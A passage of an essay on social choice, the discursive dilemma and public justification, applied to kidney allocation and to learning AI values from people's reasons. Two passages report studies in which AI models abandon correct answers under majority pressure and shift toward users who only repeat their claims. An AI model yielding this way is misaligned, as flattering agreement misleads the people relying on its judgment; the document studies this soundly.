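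The index has two weaknesses. First, it assumes that small differences in considerations should lead to small differences in rankings. Two administrators might respond the same way to nineteen statements and differ only about whether organs should go wherever they produce the most years of life. If that one difference reverses their rankings, the index treats them as inconsistent, though both may have reasoned well. Second, the index can rise because people leave. In one forum, the strongest climate sceptics left when they realised their view would not prevail, and the score then improved.

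None of these measures shows whether discussion brings people closer to the right answer. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using questions about science and technology that have a true answer, such as whether a market for supersonic air travel existed in the 1970s. In experiments with 507 people, participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one of them, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. It didn't rise among people who heard from a single AI adviser arguing for one answer (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after), but they started at about the level of guessing and so had less room to improve.

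Other participants read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. Their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before the discussion and 62.2 per cent after it, so the discussion added nothing to what they had gained from reading both sides. These results apply most directly to disputes about facts, such as how long A would live after a transplant. If a debate about dependants changed people's minds, there would be no answer key for checking whether their judgment had improved.

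Carro and colleagues also ran the discussions with AI models instead of people, and found that the models tended to give in to the majority. In panels of seven copies of one model, those in the minority abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones (16.5 versus 8.6 per cent). In panels of different models, those in the minority abandoned wrong answers more often than correct ones (27.8 versus 11.1 per cent).

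## Why voting on reasons can produce inconsistent results

If a committee still disagrees after discussing a case, its members can vote on their reasons as well as on the verdict, which gives them a record of why they decided as they did. But majorities can accept a set of reasons and reject the verdict that follows from them, even if every member's own votes are consistent.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and Chen have to choose between patients A and B, and that three propositions matter to them:

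- p: A would gain far more life than B
- q: a far larger gain in life outweighs a longer wait
- r: A should get the kidney

They all agree that r is true exactly when p and q are both true. Their judgments are:

| | p | q | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | no | no |
| Chen | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Ben trusts the forecast for A but thinks B's longer wait matters more. Chen would put a far larger gain first but doubts the forecast. Both have good grounds for rejecting r. Yet a majority accepts p, a majority accepts q, and a majority rejects r, even though p and q together imply r.

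In *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, List and Pettit (2002) describe the same pattern in a court that must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and he broke it. Two of the three judges think there was a valid contract and two think he broke it, but only one thinks both. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox. List and Pettit call it the discursive dilemma, because it can affect any group that reasons about connected questions. The votes can also be months apart, as when a political party votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence, and then has to decide in September whether to cut other spending.

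Under the premise-based procedure, the committee votes on p and q and derives the verdict from the results, so A gets the kidney. Under the conclusion-based procedure, the committee votes only on r, so B gets the kidney. The members hold the same views in both cases, so the choice of procedure decides which patient receives the transplant.

### List and Pettit's theorem

It would be natural to blame majority voting, but List and Pettit proved that many other procedures have the same problem. Their theorem is about groups of two or more people who judge a list of propositions that includes p, q, "p and q" and the negation of "p and q". In the kidney case, r takes the place of "p and q". Each person's judgments are

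- complete: for every proposition on the list, the person accepts either it or its negation
- consistent: the person never accepts both
- deductively closed: the person accepts every proposition on the list that follows from the others he or she accepts.

A procedure takes everyone's judgments and produces a set of judgments for the group. List and Pettit ask it to satisfy three conditions:

- Universal domain: it works for any combination of opinions, provided that each person's judgments are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
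- Anonymity: the result stays the same if people swap opinions with one another, so nobody's judgments have special weight.
- Systematicity: the group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and it does so in the same way for every proposition.

No procedure that satisfies these three conditions always gives the group judgments that are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Requiring a two-thirds majority or unanimity does not help, because those procedures satisfy the conditions too.

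The proof uses the fact that, under anonymity and systematicity, whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on how many people accept it. In the kidney case, two people accept p (Ana and Ben), two accept q (Ana and Chen), and two accept not-r (Ben and Chen). The group must therefore accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept r, which follows from p and q but contradicts not-r. If it accepts none, it must accept r to be complete, because it hasn't accepted not-r. But r implies p, which the group hasn't accepted.

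We can extend the argument to five people, seven people and so on by adding pairs in which one person accepts both premises and the other rejects both. Each pair adds one supporter to p, one to q and one to not-r, so the three propositions still have equal support. For an even number of people, we need only suppose that half accept r and half reject it. The group must then accept both r and not-r, or neither.

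Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt, and List and Pettit admit that it is demanding. A committee could sensibly treat a medical forecast differently from a moral principle. However, later theorems reach a similar conclusion from weaker conditions. If the group decides each proposition separately, for many sets of connected propositions the only procedures that meet the conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one particular person's judgments.

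### What a group can give up

A group can escape the theorem by relaxing any one of the requirements, but each escape has a price.

Universal domain is unnecessary if people's opinions fit a certain pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) proves that the inconsistency disappears if people can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of people, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose judgments are consistent. Ana, Ben and Chen can't form such a line. Only Chen rejects p, only Ben rejects q and only Ana accepts r, so all three would have to stand at one of the line's two ends. If Chen also rejected q, they could stand in the order Ana, Ben, Chen, and the majority would share Ben's judgments.

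Discussion might produce this kind of order. In the deliberative polls described earlier, people's rankings of policies moved modestly closer to a single line, but judgments on connected propositions may behave differently. A committee that relied on discussion would still need another procedure for cases in which its members' opinions did not fall into this order.

Giving up anonymity means letting someone decide for the group. A chair could impose her own judgments every time, or she could step in only when the votes conflict and allow the members to appeal. The result will be consistent but will depend on who the chair is.

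The premise-based procedure gives up systematicity, since the group votes on the premises and not on the verdict. List and Pettit show how bad the result can be with an example in which three employees must decide whether to forgo a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. Each employee supports the sacrifice only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two, so every premise wins a majority. The premise-based procedure therefore imposes a sacrifice that all three oppose.

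People also have to agree on which propositions are the premises. Someone who feels sure that B should get the kidney could start from that and infer that the forecast or the principle is wrong. This isn't obviously bad reasoning, since people often give up a principle when they see what it implies.

Bovens and Rabinowicz point out in *Democracy and Argument* that even if the committee members agree, the result can depend on how far back in the reasoning they vote. Suppose that either a good blood test or a good heart scan would be enough to establish p. Ana accepts only the blood test, Ben accepts only the scan, and Chen accepts neither. Ana and Ben both accept p, so it has a majority, but a majority rejects each piece of evidence. If the committee votes on the evidence instead of on p, it will reject p and give the kidney to B.

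A group can give up completeness by accepting only what a large enough majority supports. For k propositions, a majority of more than (k - 1)/k guarantees consistency. With p, q and r, that means more than two-thirds. Fewer than a third of the people then disagree with each of the group's judgments. The group makes at most three judgments, so at least one person agrees with all of them. That person is consistent, so the group's judgments are too. But Ana, Ben and Chen never have a majority of more than two-thirds, so they would reach no judgment, even though the kidney has to go to someone.

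Under the conclusion-based procedure, as List defines it in *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason*, the group gives up completeness on different propositions. It judges the conclusion r but takes no position on the premises p or q. The group can allocate the kidney, but it can't explain the decision or say how it would decide the next case.

List and Pettit see no attraction in giving up consistency or deductive closure. Giving up consistency would leave the committee both accepting and rejecting r. If it gave up deductive closure instead, it would announce that A would gain far more life and that such a gain outweighs the wait, but that B should have the kidney. Nobody could use either answer as a guide.

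### Which procedure is more often right

If there is a right answer, one can also compare the procedures by how often they reach it. Bovens and Rabinowicz do this with a model based on the jury theorem of the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. Everyone has the same chance of judging a premise correctly, and one person's errors are independent of another's. Take three judges who are each right about each premise with probability 0.7, and suppose that their errors about p and q are independent too. A majority is right about one premise if all three judges are right or exactly two are, which has probability

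0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

If p and q are both true, the premise-based verdict is right only when the majority is right about both:

0.784² ≈ 0.61

Under the conclusion-based procedure, a judge votes for r only if he or she is right about both premises, with probability 0.7² = 0.49. The probability that at least two of the three judges do so is

0.49³ + 3 × 0.49² × 0.51 ≈ 0.49

If p and q are both false, the right verdict is to reject r. The premise-based procedure fails only if the majority is wrong about both premises, and it is wrong about each with probability 0.216. So the procedure is right with probability

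1 - 0.216² ≈ 0.95

A single judge wrongly votes for r with probability 0.3² = 0.09 and is right with probability 0.91, so the conclusion-based procedure is right with probability

0.91³ + 3 × 0.91² × 0.09 ≈ 0.98

The same method gives the figures for one true premise and one false one:

| | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both premises true | 61% | 49% |
| One true, one false | 83% | 89% |
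| Both premises false | 95% | 98% |

If the two premises are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, both procedures are right about 81 per cent of the time. The conclusion-based procedure does well when r is false partly because a judge can reach the right verdict by wrong reasoning. For example, if p is true and q is false, a judge who gets both wrong still correctly rejects r.

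Bovens and Rabinowicz prove that, on their assumptions, the premise-based procedure is always better at reaching the right verdict for the right reasons. If the same majority is right about both premises, then a majority is right about p and a majority is right about q. The reverse does not hold, since the majorities that are right about p and q may be different. In the example, the premise-based procedure is right for the right reasons 61 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 49 per cent, whichever premises are true.

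If only the verdict matters, the premise-based procedure is still better in most cases. The conclusion-based procedure tends to do better with small groups, less competent judges and premises that are seldom true. Larger groups can greatly increase the premise-based procedure's advantage. With 101 judges of the same ability and two true premises, the premise-based verdict is almost certain to be right, while the conclusion-based verdict is right only about 42 per cent of the time. Each judge is slightly more likely than not to reject r, so adding judges makes a majority against r more likely.

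This is a good argument for voting on premises in value learning, because a system that will apply the group's reasons to other patients needs correct reasons as well as a correct verdict. But the calculation assumes that the judges make errors independently. The three judges probably read the same medical file, so if the forecast for A came from another patient's test results, it would mislead all of them. The calculation also assumes that q has one right answer for everyone, which fits Parfit's account of reasons better than Williams's.

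### Unanimity for opposite reasons

Voting on reasons can also reject a conclusion that everyone supports. List describes a legislature whose members all want to protect a natural habitat. Some cite its beauty, others its biodiversity, its religious significance or the tourists it attracts. Any one of these reasons would be enough to justify protection, but a majority rejects each of them. A strict premise-based procedure would therefore leave the habitat unprotected.

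The economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin argued against always following a unanimous verdict regardless of the reasons for it. He used the term "spurious unanimity" for cases where people agree on a verdict only because their beliefs and their values are both opposed, and the two disagreements cancel out.

Suppose a surgeon is 90 per cent sure that A is the healthier of the two patients and thinks the kidney should go to the healthier one, who would benefit for longer. A nurse is 90 per cent sure that A is the sicker one and thinks the kidney should go to whoever is sicker. Each thinks giving it to the wrong patient would be three times as bad as giving it to the right one would be good. The table shows the value of choosing A over B.

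| | Chance that A is healthier | Value if A is healthier | Value if A is sicker | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.9 | 1 | -3 | 0.6 |
| Nurse | 0.1 | -3 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Average of their beliefs and values | 0.5 | -1 | -1 | -1 |

Both favour A. But if we average their beliefs and average their values, B is the better choice based on those averages.

The average shouldn't settle the matter, because neither the surgeon nor the nurse holds those values, and averaging assumes that their values are on a common scale. Still, like the committee members who chose B for incompatible reasons, they would stop agreeing if an examination showed which patient was healthier. The legislators' agreement is more secure, at least if they differ only about what makes the habitat valuable, because a discovery about the habitat wouldn't have to divide them. A value learner could tell the two situations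 apart by asking each person what they would choose if the other person's factual beliefs were correct.

### Voting against a reason one accepts

The calculations above assume that people vote honestly, but the premise-based procedure gives Ben a motive not to. He wants B to get the kidney, but if he votes honestly, p and q both pass and A gets it. If he votes against p even though he believes it, p loses by two votes to one and B gets the kidney. Chen can get the same result by voting against q. As Bovens and Rabinowicz note, this tactic is impossible under the conclusion-based procedure, where nobody votes on the premises.

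In *Strategy-Proof Judgment Aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List showed that the premise-based procedure gives people no incentive to misreport if they care about the group's judgments on the reasons, but can give them one if they care only about the verdict. When everyone cares only about the verdict, the two procedures lead to the same verdict in equilibrium, where nobody could do better by voting differently. In the kidney case, Ben and Chen would both vote against p and q, and B would get the kidney, as under the conclusion-based procedure.

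The false votes could do more harm than the change of verdict. A system that learned from Ben's vote would conclude that he doubted the forecast for A. It might then try to persuade him with better medical evidence, although his real objection is about the wait. The committee could instead vote on r and ask for reasons separately, so that the reasons don't affect the verdict. Ben would then gain nothing in this case by misstating his reasons, but he might still do so if he expected a system to use them in later cases.

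### Combining arguments and attacks

Votes on p and q do not record objections and replies. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. An undercutting defeater is one kind of attack. Under one standard method of evaluation, an argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if acceptable arguments attack all its attackers.

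Suppose a committee of three considers the argument that A should get the kidney because A would gain far more life. All three members recognise the objection that A has missed several appointments, and so might not take the drugs that stop the body from rejecting a new kidney. But each thinks a different reply defeats this objection. One points out that A had no transport, another that A's sister will supervise the drugs, and the third that A has never missed a dose of any other medicine. So all three accept the argument for A. If the group keeps only the objections and replies that a majority recognises, it keeps the objection and drops all three replies, because each reply has only one supporter. The group then rejects an argument that every member accepts.

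The computer scientists Weiwei Chen and Ulle Endriss have studied which methods of combining frameworks preserve what the members agree on. One method includes every attack that at least one person recognises. In this example it keeps all three replies, so the argument for A survives. More generally, if every member thinks that a particular set of arguments contains no internal attacks and answers every attack from outside, the same is true of that set in the combined framework. Any outside attack on the set comes from some member's framework, which also contains the set's answer to it.

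The drawback is that one careless or false objection counts as much as one that everybody recognises. The method also fails to preserve some kinds of agreement. Chen and Endriss also proved an impossibility result much like the ones for judgments. Suppose a method decides each attack separately, satisfies a few other basic conditions, and guarantees that the group will accept any argument that all its members accept. That method must always copy the same member's framework.

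### Where AI alignment comes in

Two surveys from 2026 apply social choice theory, the study of how groups combine individual opinions, to training AI systems. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, mention List and Pettit's work in connection with Constitutional AI. In this method, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles called a constitution. An and Du suggest that the method replaces aggregating preferences with aggregating judgments about the principles and how they apply, which makes consistency and completeness central concerns.

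*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) deals almost entirely with comparisons between pairs of answers. It mentions constitutions in a footnote, as the product of aggregating preferences over principles, and adds that someone still has to use discretion when the principles conflict. This reasonably describes how people might choose a constitution. An and Du's description fits better once the principles have to produce verdicts, because the principles and the facts of a case can together imply an answer that most people reject.

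Suppose developers ask the public to vote on principles and, separately, to compare answers. If the public thinks like Ana, Ben and Chen, the constitution will include the principle that a far larger gain outweighs a longer wait. Most people will also accept the forecast for A, but in the comparisons most will prefer an answer that recommends B. A model trained on both the constitution and the comparisons would receive conflicting signals, and its recommendation would depend on how much weight the developers gave to each. The surveys do not report how often this happens. An and Du list two related open problems: what kinds of feedback, including people's rationales, would be enough to identify a socially desirable outcome, and how a society that disagrees should choose and update a constitution.

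Training on comparisons alone would not guarantee consistency either. Halpern and colleagues explain that one majority may prefer the first answer to the second, another the second to the third, and another the third to the first, even though each person's own ranking is consistent.

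## What can be justified to people who disagree

A group can vote consistently and still impose a rule on people who have no reason to accept it. Many political philosophers think that such a rule needs a public justification, one that gives each person bound by it reasons he or she can accept. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to impose a rule on people unless each of them has sufficient reason to accept it.
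2. People who think carefully and in good faith hold different values and religious beliefs, and will go on doing so.
3. So some considerations that seem decisive to one person are not reasons that others can accept.
4. So nobody can justify a rule to everyone by citing one such consideration alone.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification*, a reason is sufficient if something supports it and nothing defeats it. Having a sufficient reason is different from consenting. Patient A may have sufficient reason to accept a rule despite complaining about it, and someone who agrees to a rule because a doctor misinformed her may not have sufficient reason to accept it.

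The philosopher Charles Larmore defends the first step by appealing to respect. He argues that if we get people to obey only by threatening them, we treat them as objects of coercion and ignore their capacity to think for themselves. This argument may not apply to kidneys, since a hospital that gives a kidney to B instead of A doesn't threaten A. But if A has no other way to get a kidney, it would be odd to owe A less justification than we owe someone we fine for parking.

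Critics object that the first step defeats itself, because some thoughtful people reject it. For instance, some believe that a true moral rule binds everyone, whether or not they can see why. One reply is that the first step only sets a condition on the use of power, and setting a condition coerces nobody. But a hospital that drops a rule because it doesn't meet the condition also changes who gets a kidney. The reply works only if doing nothing needs less justification than acting, which is controversial.

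### Who has to accept the rule

The second step relies on what Rawls called the burdens of judgment, which explain why careful people disagree. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, he concludes that citizens who can't agree on a religion or philosophy have to consider which reasons they may reasonably give one another.

Justifying a rule to people who disagree can't mean giving everyone a veto, or a bigot could block a rule against passing over patients because of their religion. Rawls therefore counts only "reasonable" people, who are willing to propose fair terms and keep to them if others do, and who accept the "burdens of judgment", the reasons why people who reason well can still disagree. Gerald Gaus includes more people by asking what each person would believe after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from her own commitments. Jonathan Quong objects, in *What is the point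 of public reason?*, that a group defined without any moral requirements could include someone who believes he is permitted to kill infidels.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* describes the resulting dilemma. If we exclude very few people, even a ban on racial discrimination may fail the test. If we exclude many, it is unclear in what sense we have justified the rule to the people who have to live under it. Defenders of Rawls can reply that an "unreasonable" person keeps all her rights, and that the word means only that a justification need not answer her objections. This makes exclusion less alarming, but she still has to obey a rule that nobody has justified to her.

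A system that learns from stated reasons faces the same choice. It can record the bigot's reason accurately, but an accurate record doesn't settle the moral question of whether that reason should count against a rule.

### Shared reasons or each person's own

The argument's conclusion leaves open whether two people can accept a rule for different reasons, neither of which would persuade the other. Rawls and Quong hold the consensus view, that the reasons justifying a rule must be ones all reasonable people can share. Gaus and Kevin Vallier hold the convergence view, that each person may accept the rule for her own reasons. *Convergence and Consensus in Public Reason* (Vallier 2010) and *Convergence Justifications Within Political Liberalism* both defend the convergence view, though the latter acknowledges that it is a minority position.

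Suppose a hospital proposes to give each kidney to whichever suitable patient has waited longest. Miriam accepts this rule because she believes God holds every life equally sacred. She thinks that nobody should judge whose life is worth more, and that a queue makes that unnecessary. Leo, who isn't religious, accepts it because dialysis is hard to live with, so he thinks the people who have endured it longest have the strongest claim.

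| Reason for the rule | Strong consensus | Weak consensus | Convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| God holds every life equally sacred | No | No | Yes, for Miriam |
| Long dialysis strengthens a patient's claim | Only if it is everyone's reason | Yes, if all reasonable people agree that it counts | Yes, for Leo |

The strong version of the consensus view requires everyone to accept the rule for the same reason. Rawls seems to hold the weaker version, which allows people to rely on different reasons as long as everyone recognises each of them as a valid consideration. Miriam would then need a reason besides her religious one, such as that a public hospital should treat its patients as equals. She and Leo could still disagree about which shared reason was best.

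Leo's reason has to be more than secular to qualify. If he supported the rule because he thought only total happiness matters, Rawls would treat that as a controversial philosophical doctrine and exclude it along with Miriam's theology. Rawls also applied his restrictions only to constitutional questions and matters of basic justice, which may or may not include the distribution of kidneys.

The convergence view has limits too. Vallier requires a reason to be intelligible, meaning that others can see it as justified for the person who gives it, by her own standards. Leo doesn't have to believe in God to see that Miriam's reason follows from her faith. A stricter test, accessibility, requires that the reason be justified for her by standards everyone shares. If Leo and Miriam have no common standards for judging religious claims, her reason fails this test.

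### Sincerity, exclusion and deadlock

Quong objects that the convergence view allows people to be insincere. Leo could try to win Miriam's support with a theological argument that he thinks is worthless. He also has to believe that she is justified in accepting the rule for a reason he rejects, which assumes the disputed theory that justification can differ from person to person.

Convergence theorists can reply to the first point that Leo doesn't have to give Miriam a reason, because she already has one. When two people trade apples for bananas, each can be better off without knowing why the other wanted the trade. Leo could also say openly that he doesn't share her faith but thinks it supports the rule. Rawls allowed this and called it reasoning by conjecture. These replies answer the charge of insincerity fairly well, but they don't answer the second point. Anyone who thinks a false religious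 belief can't justify anything will still deny that Miriam has a justification.

The consensus view faces the opposite complaint, that it excludes people. A citizen whose faith guides everything she does may be unable to set it aside when she discusses a law, and critics say that asking her to do so favours secular citizens. Others worry that the demand for shared reasons favours people who argue dispassionately. Rawls allows religious arguments at any point if people also offer public reasons in due course, and he considers offering them a moral duty, not a legal one. So Miriam may talk about God at the hospital's public meeting, but she should also give public reasons at some point. This removes much of the burden on religious citizens, though not on those who have only religious reasons.

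Excluding Miriam's religious reason also creates a problem for a value learner. The system may still have an adequate public justification for the rule, but it will be wrong about why she supports it.

Both views risk deadlock. On the convergence view, people may also reject a rule for private reasons, so a diverse group might reject every proposal. Gaus replies that people should compare each proposal with having no rule. Suppose that without a rule, surgeons would each choose as they liked. Suppose also that a third citizen, Nadia, cares most about how long patients live. She prefers a lottery to a queue because years of dialysis leave patients in worse health for surgery.

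| | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miriam | Waiting time | Lottery | No rule | Years of life |
| Leo | Waiting time | Years of life | Lottery | No rule |
| Nadia | Years of life | Lottery | Waiting time | No rule |

Miriam would rather have no rule than one that ranks lives by their length, so her objection defeats that proposal however many patients it would help. But all three prefer both waiting time and a lottery to no rule, so either would pass. Gaus expected social evolution, not argument, to select one of them. In his last book (2021), he doubted that his earlier model would lead people to agree in many cases. The reply also means that the more people dread having no rule, the more rules can be justified to them, including some they strongly dislike.

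On the consensus view, deadlock arises because too few reasons are left to settle the question. Miriam, Leo and Nadia might all agree that waiting time and years of life count but have no shared way to weigh them. A defender of the view can let people vote among the answers that shared reasons support, but this justifies only the procedure to the losers, not the particular rule.

People may also disagree about whether a rule has passed the test. In *Convergence liberalism and the problem of disagreement concerning public justification*, Paul Billingham argues that lawmakers should follow the correct view of public justification even if some citizens think the resulting laws are not publicly justified.

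### Settling a case without settling the principle

Critics of the convergence view also say that it makes laws hard to interpret and apply. Miriam and Leo agreed on the words of the rule, but they interpret them differently because they had different reasons for agreeing. Miriam would count all of a patient's years on the list, while Leo would count only those spent on dialysis. The two administrators disagreed in a similar way about B's early listing.

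Sunstein thinks courts can accept this. He defends incompletely theorized agreements, in which judges agree on a result and a narrow explanation for it, but not on a deeper principle. They decide the next case by analogy, asking whether it resembles the earlier ones in the ways that mattered. Miriam and Leo could agree that B should have the kidney "because B has waited longer" and say no more. Learning more about B's health wouldn't make them disagree, as it would the surgeon and the nurse, whose opposed beliefs and values cancelled out.

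One objection to reasoning by analogy is that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so judges need some theory of which similarities matter. Sunstein replies that general principles can mislead even more. His example is *Buck v. Bell*, in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation in 1927. Justice Holmes argued from the general public welfare without testing that principle against narrower ones. Sunstein later conceded that analogy needs some theory, so his defence supports using modest principles more than it supports using none.

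*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) applies these ideas to training AI systems on cases. A team at the University of Washington started with legal questions people had posted online, such as a request for a legal strategy for a mobile game company. The researchers drafted several types of response, from a warning that the request broke the rules to specific advice. Legal experts said which they preferred and what would change their minds, for example learning that many of the players were children. A language model then wrote variations on each case that changed one such feature at a time, and members of the public judged how an AI should respond to them.

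If people consistently want different responses for children and adults, a model trained on their answers could learn the distinction even if they don't agree on why it matters. Caputo sees this as an incompletely theorized agreement, and thinks it respects different values more than a single list of principles would. This is still a proposal, and the team had not used the method to train a language model when he drafted the essay in 2024. He has since begun working with them.

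Caputo's main criticism is that the method doesn't determine how a model will extend the agreement to a case that differs in some new way. The experts choose which features to vary, so the examples may leave out a feature that matters to people the experts don't represent. Covering every feature with examples would be impractical. In the kidney case, suppose every training example describes patients who joined the list on the day they started dialysis. Miriam and Leo will agree about every example, and a model could fit their answers perfectly whether it counted years on the list or years on dialysis.

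Caputo suggests letting the public choose principles, having a language model generate cases from them, and asking people to judge the cases and explain their answers. When people who started from different principles choose the same answer, the system can use that agreement. He also wants the public to discuss which similarities between cases should count. People's explanations could be especially useful for deciding which cases to generate. If Miriam mentions the queue and Leo mentions dialysis, the system has reason to generate a case about a patient for whom the two differ, and their answers may show that they agree less than they seemed to.

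### Why let the public decide?

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask whether an AI system's rules should be chosen by the people it affects or by moral experts. They argue that because reasonable people disagree so deeply, developers can't be certain which rules are correct, or even that any are, and so can't justify imposing a rule by showing that it is true. Democratic approaches try to justify rules politically instead, by giving everyone affected a say.

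One argument for democracy is that it produces better rules, because people may know their own interests better than experts do, and a large group may be more accurate than a small one. But the claim about large groups assumes that there is a right answer, so it is hard to rely on if you doubt that there is one. Experts could also take a vote among themselves.

Steingrüber and Baum think that an argument from coercion is more promising, but it depends on four claims:

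- developers can coerce users through the rules they give an AI
- this coercion would be unjustified
- a democratic procedure would justify it
- experts have no other way to prevent or justify it.

They doubt that any of the four is easy to establish. An AI assistant that refuses to buy meat doesn't coerce a user who can switch to another assistant or go to the shop, but it might if everyone had to use it. The first claim is much stronger for a system that allocates kidneys than for one of many competing chatbots, because a patient usually can't pick a different allocator.

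The second claim assumes that coercion is normally wrong, although the argument began with uncertainty about morality. The two are consistent, because people can be surer of some moral claims than others. The third claim leads to a regress, because somebody has to choose the voting rules before anyone votes, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. The points everyone can agree on may also be too few to guide an AI, which is the deadlock objection again.

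Against the fourth claim, experts could use a rule designed for moral uncertainty, such as maximising "expected choiceworthiness". They would multiply each theory's score for an option by the probability that the theory is right, and add up the results. Suppose they give 60 per cent to a theory focused on years of life, which scores A at 10 and B at 5, and 40 per cent to one focused on fairness, which scores A at 2 and B at 12. Then

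A: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8

B: 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 12 = 7.8

B gets the kidney, although the experts think the theory favouring A is more likely to be right. Halving the fairness theory's scores would make A win by 6.4 to 5.4, and it is hard to say what would make one scale correct rather than the other. A patient who rejected the experts' probabilities would also have little reason to accept the result. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone. They suggest combining the two and preventing any single AI system from becoming unavoidable.

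### Keeping disagreement visible

Even if developers choose an AI's rules fairly, users may never encounter the disagreement behind them. Suppose one administrator tells an AI assistant that dependants obviously shouldn't count, and another tells it they obviously should. If the assistant agrees with both, its answers cover the range of opinion, but neither administrator has heard an opposing reason. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, argue that measuring the variety of a model's answers doesn't detect this problem. They want an assistant to say when a view is one of several reasonable ones, to point out conflicts between values, and to change its position only for a good reason.

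In each of 198 short conversations written for the study, a user makes a debatable claim and then insists on a stronger version without adding an argument. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved towards the user's view in 73.2 per cent of them. In a test with 100 conversations, the older GPT-4o did so in 81.4 per cent. Independent coders judged 18.4 per cent of Claude's revisions and 11.2 per cent of GPT-4o's to be principled.

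The first pair of figures is more informative than the second. The user never offered a new argument, so a revision could count as principled only if the model came up with a reason itself. The coders also treated ambiguous cases as giving in, so the true share of principled revisions could be higher, although the researchers call their figure an upper bound. A third of the users' claims were broadly correct, so some movement towards them may have been sensible. Both models are now old, and the researchers describe the study as an illustration, but it does show that a model can give way to a user who has only repeated himself.

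Vishwarupe and colleagues also ask who decides what counts as a principled revision. One coder might accept only published evidence, while another might also accept personal experience or a community's traditions. They propose reporting a separate score for each standard. The dispute over Miriam's religious reason is similar, since an assistant that changed its answer because of her faith would be responding to a reason that she recognises and Leo doesn't.

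### What a procedure has to record

On the consensus view, a procedure must record which considerations everyone accepts as relevant, and a case for the rule that uses only those considerations. This requires asking people about each other's reasons as well as their own. Miriam may never mention Leo's reason, the suffering that dialysis causes, but readily agree that it counts when asked.

On the convergence view, a system that learns from stated reasons must record each person's own reasons and objections, and whether that person would prefer the rule to having no rule. A summary saying that most participants "value fairness" would not be enough, because it wouldn't show whether a particular participant has a reason to accept the rule.

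Anyone who relies on incompletely theorized agreements needs to keep the full details of each case, the narrow reason people agreed on, and a note that they left the principle open. When a patient's time on the waiting list differs from their time on dialysis, that note is the system's signal to ask people again instead of extrapolating. Keeping disagreement visible also requires recording the losing side's reasons and what led people to change their minds.

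Designers who don't want to choose between consensus and convergence should record each person's reasons and ask the other participants whether they accept them. They could compile a list of shared reasons from that record, but they couldn't recover anyone's own reasons from the list. The number of judgments rises quickly as more people take part. If each of a hundred people gave one reason and judged everyone else's, the procedure would need 9,900 judgments about a single rule.

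## What to count when many people submit reasons

US federal agencies invite the public to comment before they adopt many of their regulations, and a single proposal can attract millions of comments. Officials then have to decide which comments to answer and how much the number of supporters matters. Anyone who wants an AI system to learn from many people's reasons has to make similar decisions.

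### How agencies handle comments

Lawyers call the procedure notice and comment. The National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* gives the text of the law behind it. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), a recommendation from a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, explains how it works in practice:

1. The agency publishes a proposed rule.
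2. Anyone interested can submit "data, views, or arguments" in writing.
3. The agency reads the comments, considers the relevant points, and keeps a public file called a docket.
4. If the agency adopts the rule, it publishes a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose and answers significant comments.
5. If someone challenges the rule in court, the agency has to show that it considered and answered those comments.

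An agency can skip public consultation if it has good cause, for instance because consultation would be impracticable.

In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that agencies must answer significant comments on their proposed rules. Roughly, a significant comment is one that makes a point that would affect the decision if it were right. According to *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, courts had for decades considered an agency's answers when deciding whether its rule was arbitrary, and *Perez* made answering a separate procedural duty.

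The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2024) shows how much one unanswered objection can matter. The agency had proposed a single plan to reduce ozone pollution from 23 states, and chose the most cost-effective measures assuming that all 23 would take part. Commenters warned that different measures might be the most cost-effective if some states dropped out. Twelve did, because of other court cases, and they accounted for over 70 per cent of the emissions the plan was meant to address. The agency had said only that the plan would continue in the remaining states. The court voted five to four to suspend the plan for the states and companies that had challenged it, finding that the agency had probably failed to explain it reasonably.

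The strength of this objection did not depend on how many people made it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) tells commenters that "the comment process is not a vote" and that one well-supported comment may carry more weight than a thousand form letters. But it adds that public support or opposition may help guide important policies. ACUS explicitly takes no position on whether agencies should consider how many comments support a view.

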